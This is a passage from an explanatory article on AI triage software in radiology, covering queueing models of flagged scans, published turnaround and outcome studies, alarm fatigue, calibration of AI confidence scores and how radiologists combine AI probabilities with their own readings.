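Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how large this effect can be. Suppose scans arrive at random and one radiologist reads them in order of arrival. Reading times average 10 minutes and follow an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are very long. The radiologist is busy 90% of the time and finishes each scan before opening the next.

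Let R be the average time that a new scan waits for the reading in progress to end. With exponential readings, a reading in progress has another 10 minutes to run on average, however long it has already lasted. The radiologist is busy for 90% of arrivals, so R is 0.9 × 10 = 9 minutes. If ρ is the share of time the radiologist is busy, the average wait without flags is

W = R/(1 − ρ) = 9/0.1 = 90 minutes

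which agrees with the standard formula for a single queue in the lecture notes by Odoni (2006), *Queueing Systems*.

Now suppose that software flags 10% of the scans and that these take as long to read as the others. The radiologist spends a share ρ₁ = 0.09 of the time on flagged scans and ρ₂ = 0.81 on the rest. A flagged scan waits for the reading in progress and for any flagged scans already in the queue. The number of flagged scans in the queue equals their arrival rate multiplied by their average wait, so reading them takes ρ₁W₁ minutes on average. That gives W₁ = R + ρ₁W₁. Solving this, and doing the same for unflagged scans, produces the formulas that Virtamo gives in *Priority queues*:

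W₁ = R/(1 − ρ₁) = 9/0.91 ≈ 9.9 minutes

W₂ = R/((1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ₁ − ρ₂)) = 9/(0.91 × 0.1) ≈ 98.9 minutes

Unflagged scans wait longer because the radiologist reads flagged scans first, even those that arrive later. The average wait across all patients is still 0.1 × 9.9 + 0.9 × 98.9 = 90 minutes. Flags don't help the radiologist read faster, so they can only shift waiting time from some patients to others.

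An urgent case that the AI misses goes unflagged and waits 99 minutes instead of 90. *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) accounts for this by averaging the waits for flagged and missed urgent cases, weighted by the software's sensitivity. If the software catches 90% of urgent cases, the average urgent case waits 0.9 × 9.9 + 0.1 × 98.9, or about 19 minutes. That is 71 minutes less than without flags, but one urgent patient in ten waits 9 minutes longer.

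The saving depends heavily on how busy the radiologist is. The table repeats the calculation for other workloads, still with 10% of scans flagged.

| Share of time the radiologist is busy | Wait without flags | Wait if flagged | Wait if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.3 min | 3.1 min | 4.4 min |
| 50% | 10.0 min | 5.3 min | 10.5 min |
| 80% | 40.0 min | 8.7 min | 43.5 min |
| 90% | 90.0 min | 9.9 min | 98.9 min |
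| 95% | 190.0 min | 10.5 min | 209.9 min |

A radiologist who is busy 30% of the time has almost no queue to reorder, so a flag saves about a minute. Thompson and colleagues, all at the FDA, reached the same conclusion with a more detailed model that included a second radiologist and emergency cases that override the AI's order. In their model, triage saved the most time in busy, short-staffed departments.

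Their model also assumes that the radiologist interrupts the current reading whenever a flagged scan arrives. In the example above, this would cut the wait for flagged scans from 10 minutes to 1 and add another minute to the wait for all other scans. The authors acknowledge that some radiologists would rather finish the scan they are reading.

Flagged scans wait longer when the software flags more of them. If it flagged 70% of the scans in the example instead of 10%, the flagged ones would wait 24 minutes and the rest about 4 hours. A manufacturer that lowers the cut-off so that the software misses fewer urgent cases therefore lengthens the wait for the urgent cases the software catches and for those it still misses.

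### Pulmonary embolism

Researchers at the FDA and the University of Chicago tested this kind of model against real waiting times in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*. They compared 4,694 CT scans for suspected pulmonary embolism taken before the hospital introduced a commercial triage product with 6,558 taken afterwards. For patients who had an embolism, they measured the time from the end of the scan to the first report.

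| | Before AI | After AI | Observed saving | Saving predicted by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 68.9 min | 46.7 min | 22.2 min | 29.6 min |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | 44.8 min | 42.0 min | 2.8 min (not significant) | 2.1 min |

A new examination of any type arrived every 2.2 minutes on average during working hours and every 3.2 minutes at other times. This modest difference in workload determined whether the saving was useful or almost zero.

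The close match between model and reality is less impressive than it looks. The researchers assumed three radiologists were on duty, but the department usually had three or four, and with four the model predicts almost no time saved, even in working hours. They also had to discard 5,327 of the 16,579 scans because the scan was recorded as finishing after its report. The period with AI began around December 2019, so the pandemic may also have changed the workload.

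The flags probably delayed other patients at this hospital only slightly. The software analysed only one type of scan and, judging by the paper's figures, flagged about 1 in 200 of all the examinations these radiologists read. At that rate, the unflagged patients in the 90-minute queue above would wait less than half a minute longer.

Other hospitals had mixed results, which the Chicago paper attributes to differences in workload and staffing. It cites Rothenberg and colleagues (2023), who found in a prospective evaluation that average reporting time for scans with an embolism fell from 52.1 to 44.0 minutes, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.11). Batra and colleagues found a significant saving of 12 minutes, while Schmuelling and colleagues found a non-significant saving of 7 minutes.

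Reporting time fell most for clots found by chance on scans done for other reasons, such as checking on a cancer. Nobody expects these scans to be urgent, so they can wait for days. Topff and colleagues found that the median reporting time for scans with such clots fell from 7,772 minutes (more than five days) to 148. Savage and colleagues studied the same use in 2024 and found no significant change.

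### Bleeding inside the skull

*Advanced machine learning in action* describes a trial run in early 2017 in which an algorithm checked 347 head CT scans that doctors had ordered as routine and moved 94 of them to the urgent list. Radiologists read the upgraded scans after a median of 19 minutes and the others after a median of 512. These medians describe different patients in the same weeks, so they show that radiologists read urgent scans before routine ones, but not how long the 94 patients would have waited without AI. The review *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* nevertheless presents them as a reduction from 512 to 19 minutes.

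In the same trial, 60 of the 94 upgraded scans showed bleeding. The algorithm's sensitivity was 70%, which implies that about 26 other patients with bleeding stayed on the routine list, where half of the scans waited more than eight hours.

Emergency scans leave less room for improvement because radiologists already read them quickly. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* (Ginat, 2021) measured how long each of 8,723 head CT scans waited before a radiologist opened it. Radiologists opened flagged scans sooner than unflagged ones for inpatients and outpatients, but not significantly sooner for emergency patients. The study compared flagged with unflagged scans rather than comparing periods with and without AI.

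*Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Savage, Tanwar and colleagues, 2024) compared radiologists' reading of head CT scans at one centre with and without AI. They read 3,716 scans without AI and then 6,238 with a product that showed a pop-up alert when it detected possible bleeding. For scans that showed bleeding, the average reporting time was 147.1 minutes without AI and 149.9 minutes with it. Sensitivity did not change significantly, but specificity fell from 99.8% to 99.3%, or about 5 more false positives for every 1,000 patients without bleeding. The researchers concluded that their results do not support using AI to triage scans for bleeding.

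A benefit may not show up in reporting time if the radiologist phones the treating doctor before finishing the report. Seyam, Weikert and colleagues (2022) examined 4,450 head CT scans from before and after a hospital introduced AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Using AI to detect brain hemorrhage on CT improves ED workflow*, average reporting time rose from 60 to 63 minutes, but the time until someone told the treating doctor about a bleed fell from 70 to 63 minutes. In working hours, this notification time fell from 96 to 78 minutes. In Chicago, too, the saving came in the busier part of the week.

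### Large vessel stroke

In a large vessel stroke, a clot blocks one of the brain's main arteries. Doctors can often remove the clot through a tube threaded from an artery in the groin or arm, but brain tissue dies while they prepare. The software usually alerts both the stroke team and the radiologist, so it can save time at other steps after the scan as well as in the reading queue.

*Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* cites a group of patients in which the team learned of the blockage 22 minutes sooner with AI than with standard care. Doctors punctured the artery to begin treatment 23 minutes sooner. The similar figures suggest that all the time saved came from the earlier alert.

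Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues (2023) ran a stronger test in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, a cluster-randomised trial at four stroke centres in the Houston area. The centres switched the software on one after another in random order, so a general improvement over time was less likely to be mistaken for an effect of the AI. With the software on, the time from arrival to the start of treatment was about 11 minutes shorter. But the alerts came with a group messaging system for the stroke team, which may account for part of the gain.

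### Chest radiographs

*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, August 2026) reported a much larger effect. Eight radiologists at a Singapore hospital read 1,054 chest radiographs in order of arrival. After a four-week break, they read the same films in an order set by AI software that also drafted the reports. The average time from the start of a reading session to a finished report fell from 876 to 82 minutes.

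Triage can't have caused most of this drop, because reordering a queue helps some patients at the expense of others, and here the average fell by 94% for critical films and by 89% for normal ones, which the AI placed last. The researchers give faster reporting as one reason. The median time to read a film and write the report fell from 2 minutes to about half a minute.

Even that doesn't account for the difference. If the eight radiologists shared the films evenly, each read about 132. At 4 minutes per film, the last report would have been ready in less than 9 hours, yet the average report in the first session was ready after more than 14 hours. The radiologists read the films as they came in during the first session and from a saved set in the second, so the first session's average probably includes time spent waiting for films or doing other work.

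The effect of triage is easier to see within the second session, when the median time was 19 minutes for critical films and 64 minutes for normal ones. In the first session, times did not differ significantly between categories. Triage therefore put critical films about 45 minutes ahead of normal ones, although only 28 films were critical.

### Faster reports and patient outcomes

An earlier report helps a patient only if someone acts on it earlier. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 140 studies, found that the 20 studies of screening and triage emphasised time and workflow more than studies of diagnosis did.

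LungIMPACT, a randomised trial in five English hospital trusts, followed patients further. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports on 93,326 chest radiographs requested by general practitioners and other primary care staff between July 2023 and December 2024. On randomly chosen days, the software notified the department of every film it classified as abnormal so that someone could report it at once; on other days it sent no notifications. The person reporting the film could see the AI's marks on all days, so the trial isolates the effect of the flag.

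| Median time from the radiograph | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| To the report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To an urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days |
| To a diagnosis of lung cancer | 46 days | 44 days |
| To the start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. Cancer stage at diagnosis did not differ significantly either. Many of the CT scans were unrelated to the radiograph, which is why the median time to a scan is longer than the time to a diagnosis. When the researchers counted only scans within 14 days, the median was 8 days in both groups.

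The flags saved about 13 hours in a process that took more than six weeks. In April 2025, the median wait for a chest CT in England was 15 days, so patients with an earlier report mostly joined the CT queue a little sooner. The trial included only 558 cancers, and its results are compatible with diagnosis anywhere from 17% sooner to 16% later, so a modest benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely.

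In an earlier trial by some of the same researchers, the gain was larger because radiographers reported each film immediately and could send the patient for a CT scan the same day. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 to 32 days. In LungIMPACT, only 88 patients had a CT scan on the day of their radiograph when flags were used, and 84 when they were not. Woznitza and colleagues therefore advise against using AI to prioritise these radiographs unless hospitals also change the steps that follow.

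Some studies of bleeding inside the skull do report better outcomes. In *The impact on clinical outcomes after 1 year of implementation*, Kotovich, Twig and colleagues (2023) compared patients treated at an Israeli trauma centre in 2017, before it introduced triage software, with those treated there in 2019. They reported that 30-day mortality fell from 27.7% to 17.5%, but did not fall similarly among patients with strokes or heart attacks.

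The flag is unlikely to be the cause, because the turnaround time for CT scans hardly changed. The share of patients taking anti-clotting drugs, which can make bleeding worse, also fell from 42% to 29%. The statistical model adjusted for this, but other differences between the two years may remain.

The calculation exaggerates the fall in mortality because the researchers left out patients who died more than 30 days after admission, even though these patients had survived the 30 days being measured. This removed 61 of the 289 patients from the earlier group but only 23 of the 298 from the later one. With them included, the paper's counts give 63 deaths within 30 days among 289 patients (21.8%) and 48 among 298 (16.1%), a difference that is not statistically significant in a simple test.

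Shorter hospital stays are just as hard to attribute to the flag. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* describes a before-and-after study by Petry and colleagues in which the average stay for patients with bleeding fell from 10.9 to 9.6 days. In another, by Davis and colleagues, time in the emergency department fell from 471 to 425 minutes among patients without bleeding. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Radiology*, reporting time in Davis's study fell by only 8 minutes. Correct flags don't move patients without bleeding up the queue, so most of the 46 minutes must have another explanation. Doctors may have sent people home sooner when the software flagged nothing, or the department may have improved in other ways.

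### How doctors act on "normal" and "abnormal"

Flags can also affect decisions outside the radiology department. *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* (Kuang, Fong and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 doctors at a public clinic in Singapore where commercial software labels each chest radiograph "normal" or "abnormal". The doctors also see a heat map and a table of findings. They can act on a "normal" radiograph straight away, and a radiologist reports it by the next day. An "abnormal" radiograph goes to a radiologist for an early report the same day.

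The doctors found the "normal" label more useful than the "abnormal" one. One liked that "we can discharge the patient much faster". After an "abnormal" label, many preferred to wait for the radiologist because they thought the software raised too many false alarms. Doctors who were confident in reading radiographs sometimes acted at once, particularly when the finding was obvious and matched their own impression. A heat map with one highlighted area helped, but one doctor could not decide what to do when several areas were highlighted.

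So doctors often waited when the label moved a film up the queue, and acted when it moved the film down. A wrong "normal" is therefore more dangerous than the queue formulas imply, because the patient may already have gone home when the radiologist reads the film. The clinic can call patients back, and the doctors described the radiologist's later report as a safety net. They also valued sharing legal responsibility with a radiologist, and one thought it would be unfair for the family doctor to carry all of it.

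The clinic had lowered the software's cut-off from 0.15 to 0.10 to miss fewer abnormal films. In an earlier validation, the lower cut-off gave a sensitivity of 93.2% and a specificity of 71.7%. Of the films labelled "normal", 91.3% were normal and about 1 in 11 was abnormal. The published figures imply that half the films in that validation were abnormal, so in a healthier population a smaller share of the films labelled "normal" would be abnormal.

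In use, the software labelled 410 of 587 films (70%) "abnormal". With the validated sensitivity and specificity, that would happen only if about 64% of the films were abnormal. Either this clinic takes radiographs of unusually sick patients, or the software raises more false alarms there than it did in the validation. With seven films in ten flagged, a flagged film moves ahead of only the other three, so the priority makes little difference.

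Several doctors believed that radiologists' reports now arrived faster, but the researchers did not measure this. One doctor ordered only about two chest radiographs among more than 40 patients a day and saw little effect on the clinic's work. The interviews show what these doctors found useful and when they trusted the software, but not whether they made better decisions with it.

### Unflagged cases and alarm fatigue

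Clinicians can easily mistake an unflagged scan for a normal one. The FDA warned about this in its 2022 letter to health care providers on stroke triage software. The software cannot rule out a blocked artery, because it may miss the blockage or not analyse the artery that contains it. A doctor who suspects a stroke therefore needs someone to read the scan promptly, whether or not the software flags it.

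The risk varies with the type of abnormality. Seyam and colleagues found that the software detected only 69.2% of subdural bleeds, which lie between the brain and its outer covering, and warned of "a false sense of security". Sridharan, Seah Xin Hui and colleagues (2024) found in *Real-World evaluation of an AI triaging system for chest X-rays* that software put 82% of urgent films in the urgent category. The other 18% would have waited with less serious cases.

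In LungIMPACT, the AI found nothing abnormal on the radiographs of 55 of the 558 patients with lung cancer. The person reporting the film also called it normal in 33 of these cases, and the median wait for a diagnosis in those 33 was 177 days, compared with 38 days when both found something abnormal. Some of the cancers may not have been visible on the film, so this doesn't prove that the AI's result made anyone careless.

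False alarms can outnumber correct flags when a condition is rare. They cause alarm fatigue, in which people stop taking alerts seriously because so many are wrong. Woznitza and colleagues call this the "cry wolf" effect and add that readers who concentrate on flagged films may become less alert to abnormalities on unflagged ones.

Their trial did not measure fatigue, but it shows why fatigue could matter. The AI and the radiology report disagreed on 30% of the films. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these disagreements and found something that needed action in 4,994, or 19%. Staff said they could dismiss most false alarms quickly. Yet 53 patients with lung cancer had a radiograph that the AI flagged as abnormal but the report described as normal, and their median time to diagnosis was 106 days. The researchers knew of only a few clear reporting errors among these cases, so the AI may often have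 flagged something other than the cancer.

Adjusting the cut-off lowers one of these risks but raises the other. A hospital can limit the harm from missed cases by setting a maximum wait, after which an unflagged scan moves to the front of the queue. It can also let doctors mark a scan as urgent, whatever the software finds.

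## What confidence and severity numbers add

Some products show a number when the clinician opens the examination, which keeps detail that a flag or colour removes. The table shows four quantities that can look similar on a screen, using one hypothetical lung nodule as an example.

| Number | Example | What it tells the clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.91 | The software rates this nodule as more suspicious than one that scores 0.80 |
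| Calibrated probability | 30% | About 30 of every 100 nodules with this figure are cancers |
| Uncertainty | 10% to 60% | How far the right probability could be from 30% |
| Severity measurement | 9 mm | How large the nodule is, whether or not it is a cancer |

A raw score is easy to mistake for a probability because it usually lies between 0 and 1, but it is often too close to one end or the other. Healthcare in Europe quotes Sarah Verboom, a Dutch researcher on mammography AI, who warns that deep neural networks "tend to be overconfident in their predictions". Developers can correct the scores using cases with known diagnoses. For example, if 30% of the nodules that score about 0.91 are cancerous, the display should show 30% for a nodule with that score.

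Uncertainty is harder to estimate. One method is to train several networks and compare their outputs. If five networks' estimates of cancer risk fall between 28% and 32%, the average of 30% is fairly reliable. If the estimates range from 5% to 70%, the average could still be 30%, but it is less reliable, possibly because the nodule is unlike anything in the training data.

### Calibration and its error

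The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort cases into bins by their stated probability and compare the average probability in each bin with the share of cases that have the finding. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more cases:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |p_b − f_b|

n_b is the number of cases in a bin, N is the total number of cases, p_b is the average stated probability in the bin, and f_b is the share of cases in the bin with the finding. The table gives results for 1,000 invented cases.

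| Average stated probability | Cases | Cases with the finding | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 30 (5%) | 5 points |
| 50% | 200 | 60 (30%) | 20 points |
| 90% | 200 | 140 (70%) | 20 points |

The ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.2 × 20 = 11 percentage points. Because the ECE is an average, it can be low even when errors are large among the few patients with high scores, who often matter most. Software can also have a low ECE without being useful. In this example, 230 of the 1,000 patients have the finding, so software that gave everyone a probability of 23% would have an ECE of zero but wouldn't help a clinician identify which patients have it.

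Calibration also holds only for patients like those the developer tested. Suppose a score of 80% is well calibrated in a test set where half the cases are positive. That score multiplies the odds of the finding by 4, from 1:1 before the scan to 4:1 after it. In a clinic where 2% of patients have the finding, the same score raises the odds from 2:98 to 8:98, which is a probability of 8/106, or about 7.5%.

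A score of 95% in the test set would correspond to about 28% in the clinic, and 99% to about 67%. The calculation assumes that the disease differs between the two only in how common it is, not in how it looks. If the clinic also sees earlier or milder disease, the developer needs to recalibrate the software on local cases.

### "High confidence" that meant 38%

Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024) made such a correction in *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust* before showing a real AI model's results to 20 radiologists and trainees at seven Dutch medical centres. The software marked lung nodules on CT scans and classed each as benign or malignant. Beside each class, it showed how often such a result was correct and a small bar graph for low, medium or high confidence.

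| AI confidence | "Malignant" correct | "Benign" correct |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 25% | 94% |
| Medium | 30% | 97% |
| High | 38% | More than 99% |

A nodule that the software called malignant with high confidence was more likely to be benign than malignant. The software was right far more often when it called a nodule benign with low confidence. The labels ranked results only within each class, so a radiologist looking only at the bar graph could easily have taken "high" to mean "probably cancer". The percentage prevents that mistake and shows that a "benign" result with low confidence leaves a 6% risk of cancer, which may justify another scan.

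Each radiologist assessed seven scans, first without the AI and then with it. They gave the correct follow-up advice in 94 of 140 assessments without the AI and in 100 with it. Their confidence in their estimate of the cancer risk rose in 42 assessments and fell in 8. But all seven patients had lung cancer, so the study provides little evidence about whether the display would cause needless alarm in patients without cancer. Every radiologist saw the confidence information, so the effect of the numbers alone is also unknown.

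A chest radiograph tool that covers 124 findings instead displays a confidence bar, which shows how far the AI's score lies above or below the cut-off for each finding and how uncertain the prediction is. Groups of four to seven radiologists tried successive versions and commented on them. One emergency doctor, when unsure about a case, liked seeing that the AI's prediction was uncertain too, because this made it easier to disagree with the AI.

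The bar separates a clear pneumothorax from a borderline one, which a yes-or-no result can't do. The developers' borderline example turned out to be a false alarm. Distance from the cut-off is not a probability, because findings can differ in their cut-offs and in how common they are. The interviews show what the doctors liked about the bar but did not test whether it made anyone more accurate.

### How to combine the AI's number with one's own reading

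Suppose 20% of patients in a clinic have pneumonia. A radiologist reads a film and estimates the chance at 50%. The AI, which is well calibrated for this clinic, also gives 50%. The radiologist could reasonably end up anywhere between 50% and 80%, depending on how much of the evidence the two share.

The odds of pneumonia before anyone looks at the film are 0.25, and a probability of 50% means odds of 1. The radiologist and the AI have therefore each found evidence that multiplies the odds by 4. If the two pieces of evidence were independent among patients with pneumonia and among patients without it, the combined odds would be

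0.25 × 4 × 4 = 4

or a probability of 80%. But if both are responding to the same grey patch at the base of the lung, the AI has added nothing and the answer is still 50%. A radiologist who moves to 80% has counted the patch twice.

When a radiologist and an AI read the same image, treating their readings as independent evidence probably counts some information twice. AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, an account of Verboom's work, reports that radiologists made more mistakes on the mammograms the AI was less certain about. An image that misleads one reader may well mislead the other, so their agreement on a difficult case is weaker evidence than it seems.

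A clinician can reduce the problem by making an estimate before looking at the AI's number, then asking what the AI could have detected that the first reading missed. A large change to the estimate makes sense if the AI's mark reveals an overlooked lesion, but the number should have less influence if the mark covers an area the clinician has already considered. A fever, a blood test or an earlier scan that the AI has not seen is closer to independent evidence, so the multiplication above is more nearly correct in those cases.

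AI can be useful even when it relies on the same evidence as radiologists. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) models software that decides only the clearest negative or positive mammograms, and accounts for the correlation between the AI's scores and the radiologists'. Such software can improve on radiologists' results even when the AI is no better than they are.

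### How radiologists use AI probabilities

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026, first issued in July 2023) provides the most detailed evidence on how radiologists combine AI predictions with their own judgement. The researchers recruited 227 radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, to read chest radiographs from 324 past patients. The radiologists used a slider to give the probability of each finding and stated whether it needed treatment or follow-up. They read some radiographs with probabilities from the AI model CheXpert and some without. The researchers also varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use.

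The reference standard was the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. The main analysis covered two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lung, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists on these findings. Its area under the curve was 0.85, and the best possible combination of a radiologist's estimate with the AI's would have reached 0.88.

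The radiologists achieved none of this gain on average. With the AI, their estimates moved 18% closer to its probabilities but no closer to the reference standard, and they took about 4% longer. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average combines gains in some cases with losses in others. Radiologists did better with the AI when it gave a probability close to zero, and worse when it gave one in the middle of the range. The AI also helped radiologists who were unsure, but it hurt the performance of those who had been confident, and usually right, that a finding was absent.

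To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who combines evidence by Bayes' rule, the multiplication of odds used above. In logarithms, the multiplication becomes a sum, and the researchers can attach a weight to each part:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

For an ideal reader, the AI and the radiologist's own reading both have a weight of 1, and the likelihood ratio accounts for what the radiologist has already seen. The formula that best fitted the real radiologists had a weight of 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own reading, so they gave the AI too little weight. It also used a likelihood ratio that left out the overlap between the two, so they treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own.

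These mistakes don't cancel out. A reader who only gives the AI too little weight still moves in the right direction and benefits, but one who ignores the overlap can move in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a finding, the radiologist sees a suspicious shadow and estimates 60%, and the AI gives 30%. Because 30% is three times the usual rate, a reader who treats it as independent evidence becomes more suspicious. With the weights above, the estimate rises from 60% to 67%. But if the AI normally gives such shadows a much higher figure when the finding is present, 30% is evidence against it and the estimate should fall.

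Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by how the radiologists' estimates should have changed and how they would have changed if the radiologists had ignored the overlap.

| Change predicted when the overlap is ignored | Share of readings | Effect of the AI on radiologists' average error |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 points |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 52.4% | +3.2 points |
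| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 points |

Weighted by their shares, the three effects add up to about +0.2 points, which is why the average looks as though nothing happened.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should usually give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's result. For cloudy areas in the lung, this division of work would reduce both errors and reading time. If missing the finding were very harmful, radiologists would read about half the cases, most of them without the AI. The calculation covers only one finding at a time, though a real radiograph can have several. It also measures errors against expert opinion rather than a confirmed diagnosis.

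The radiologists in the experiment received a written and video introduction to the AI and 50 example cases, but no feedback on how well they used it. In practice, people may learn to use it better with experience. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed the use of AI for pulmonary embolism over five years and found that radiologists' disagreement with the software dropped sharply at first and then levelled off. That could mean they had learned when to trust it or had stopped questioning it. The radiologists accepted negative results more readily than positive ones, which fits the finding that AI helps most when it predicts with high confidence that nothing is there.

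Like these radiologists, participants in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), another experiment on how people revise their estimates after AI advice, tended to give AI too little weight.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data on the 227 radiologists to see who benefits from AI. Across 15 findings, average accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. When Martin considered accuracy and calibration together, less accurate radiologists gained more from AI, as did those whose average confidence was close to their actual accuracy. The second result is plausible, since people who know how often they are wrong should be better at deciding when to accept help, but it depends on how calibration is measured. The link was no longer significant when Martin used a ten-bin expected calibration error (ECE) instead of the overall gap between confidence and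 accuracy.

### How AI changes clinicians' confidence

A number could be worth showing if it made clinicians more certain when they were right and less certain when they were wrong. In the studies that recorded clinicians' confidence, it usually rose after they saw the AI's results, but few of these studies compared confidence in right and wrong answers. Most tested AI assistance as a whole rather than a number alone.

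In *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection* (2026), students, general dentists and dental radiologists judged how deep tooth decay had spread. Without AI, all three groups were more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones. With AI, confidence rose for both kinds of answer, but the difference shrank among the students and general dentists, so their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right.

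*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) covers 2,230 mammogram readings by trainee radiologists. After the trainees saw the AI's result, their confidence rose in 372 readings and fell in 57. Trainees who were already very confident changed their BI-RADS category in 3.6% of readings, compared with 27.0% when their confidence was 2 out of 5. AI advice is therefore unlikely to correct mistakes that a reader feels sure about.

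Two radiologists in *Distinguishing benign and malignant myxoid soft tissue tumors* (2025) read MRI scans before and after seeing a machine-learning score. They were right in 61 of 84 readings without the score and 64 with it. They felt confident in 33 readings without the score, of which 3 were wrong, and in 35 with it, of which 2 were wrong. In the 51 readings they were unsure about before seeing the score, they were right 31 times and the software was right 39 times. If they had kept their confident answers and used the software's answer whenever they were unsure, they would have been right in 69 readings. The sample is too small to prove that this rule would work elsewhere, but the results fit Agarwal's finding that radiologists give AI too little weight.

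### One risk or a probability for each diagnosis

A well-calibrated number can still answer the wrong question. In 2020, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, compared several ways of presenting the output of one real AI model. Their 302 participants, more than half of them dermatologists, had to assign photographs of pigmented skin lesions to one of seven diagnoses. They answered first without help and then with one of these displays:

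- a probability for each of the seven diagnoses;
- a single probability that the lesion was malignant;
- similar images with known diagnoses.

The seven probabilities raised accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. The other two displays did not improve it. A second look at the photograph is unlikely to explain the gain, because participants got one with every display.

Participants had to choose a diagnosis, and the single risk of malignancy didn't help them distinguish a melanoma from a basal cell carcinoma, since both can have a high risk. It might have been more useful if they had been deciding whether to do a biopsy. Similar images contained relevant information, but participants had to work out the diagnosis from them, which took 16.5 seconds on average, compared with 4.6 seconds for the seven probabilities. They looked at fewer of the images as the experiment went on.

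The full list also affected when people changed their diagnosis. They nearly always switched to the AI's first choice, and when they kept a different diagnosis, the AI had usually ranked it second or third. Experts who were confident in their first answer gained nothing from the AI.

The same display lowered accuracy when the researchers moved the highest probability from the correct diagnosis to a random wrong one. The participants' median change in accuracy went from a gain of 9.5 points to a loss of 6.3. Experts were also misled, and they could not tell from the precise percentages that the AI had failed.

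### Showing that the AI is unsure

A separate estimate of uncertainty is meant to give that warning. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (2026), nine physicians checked outlines that an AI had drawn around infected tissue on MRI. Across 270 assessments, they took an average of 39 seconds with the uncertainty display and 45 without it. Trust in the outlines rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale.

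A good uncertainty display should raise trust in accurate outlines and lower it in poor ones. Higher average trust is not necessarily an improvement, because an average can't show whether the display did this.

For mammography, the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a use of uncertainty that doesn't depend on how radiologists interpret it. Verboom's team used an AI model that gave a probability of cancer and, separately, its certainty about that probability. In a simulation on past examinations, the team used the AI's result for the 38% of cases in which it was certain and radiologists' original readings for the rest. The number of cancers found and the number of women called back for more tests did not change. The AI's area under the curve was 0.96 when it was certain and 0.87 when it was not, so it was more reliable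 when it was certain.

A system presented at RSNA's conference in late 2026 instead shows the uncertainty to the radiologist. It sorts AI results into reliable positives, reliable negatives and uncertain results, for which it advises radiologists to rely on their own judgement (Hall, 2026, *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*). This approach is broadly consistent with Agarwal's results, in which AI did the most harm when the probability it gave was in the middle of the range.

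| | Unassisted reading | Standard AI | AI with uncertainty zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61.7% | 73.3% | 95% (93% in the article's summary) |
| Share of negative results that were correct | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

Radiologists seem to have taken part, because the comparison includes unassisted reading and Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, said that "larger reader studies are needed". Hall doesn't give the number of readers or cases. Specificity, positive predictive value and area under the curve did not differ significantly. A 33-point rise in sensitivity would normally increase the area under the curve too, so the study was probably small.

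The test cases were also very different from ordinary screening. A third of the negative readings were wrong at a sensitivity of 61.7%, which implies that about half the women had cancer, unless specificity was unusually low. In real screening, fewer than 1 in 100 women have cancer, so more than 99% of negative readings would be correct even without AI. Telling radiologists when to ignore the AI looks promising, but this result can't be used to predict how many extra cancers they would find.

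### Measurements and treatment thresholds

Severity numbers matter most when care changes at a fixed value. The Dutch radiologists based their follow-up advice on the Fleischner guidelines, which usually recommend no routine follow-up for a single solid lung nodule smaller than 6 mm in a low-risk patient. Measurements of 5.8 mm and 6.2 mm can therefore lead to different care, even if the nodules are identical.

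Suppose the software's measurements vary around the true diameter with a standard deviation of 0.8 mm. If it reports 6.4 mm, there is roughly a 31% chance that the nodule is really under 6 mm, but if it reports 9 mm, there is almost no chance. Because measurement error can put a nodule on the wrong side of the 6 mm threshold, a display should show the likely range when it includes that threshold.

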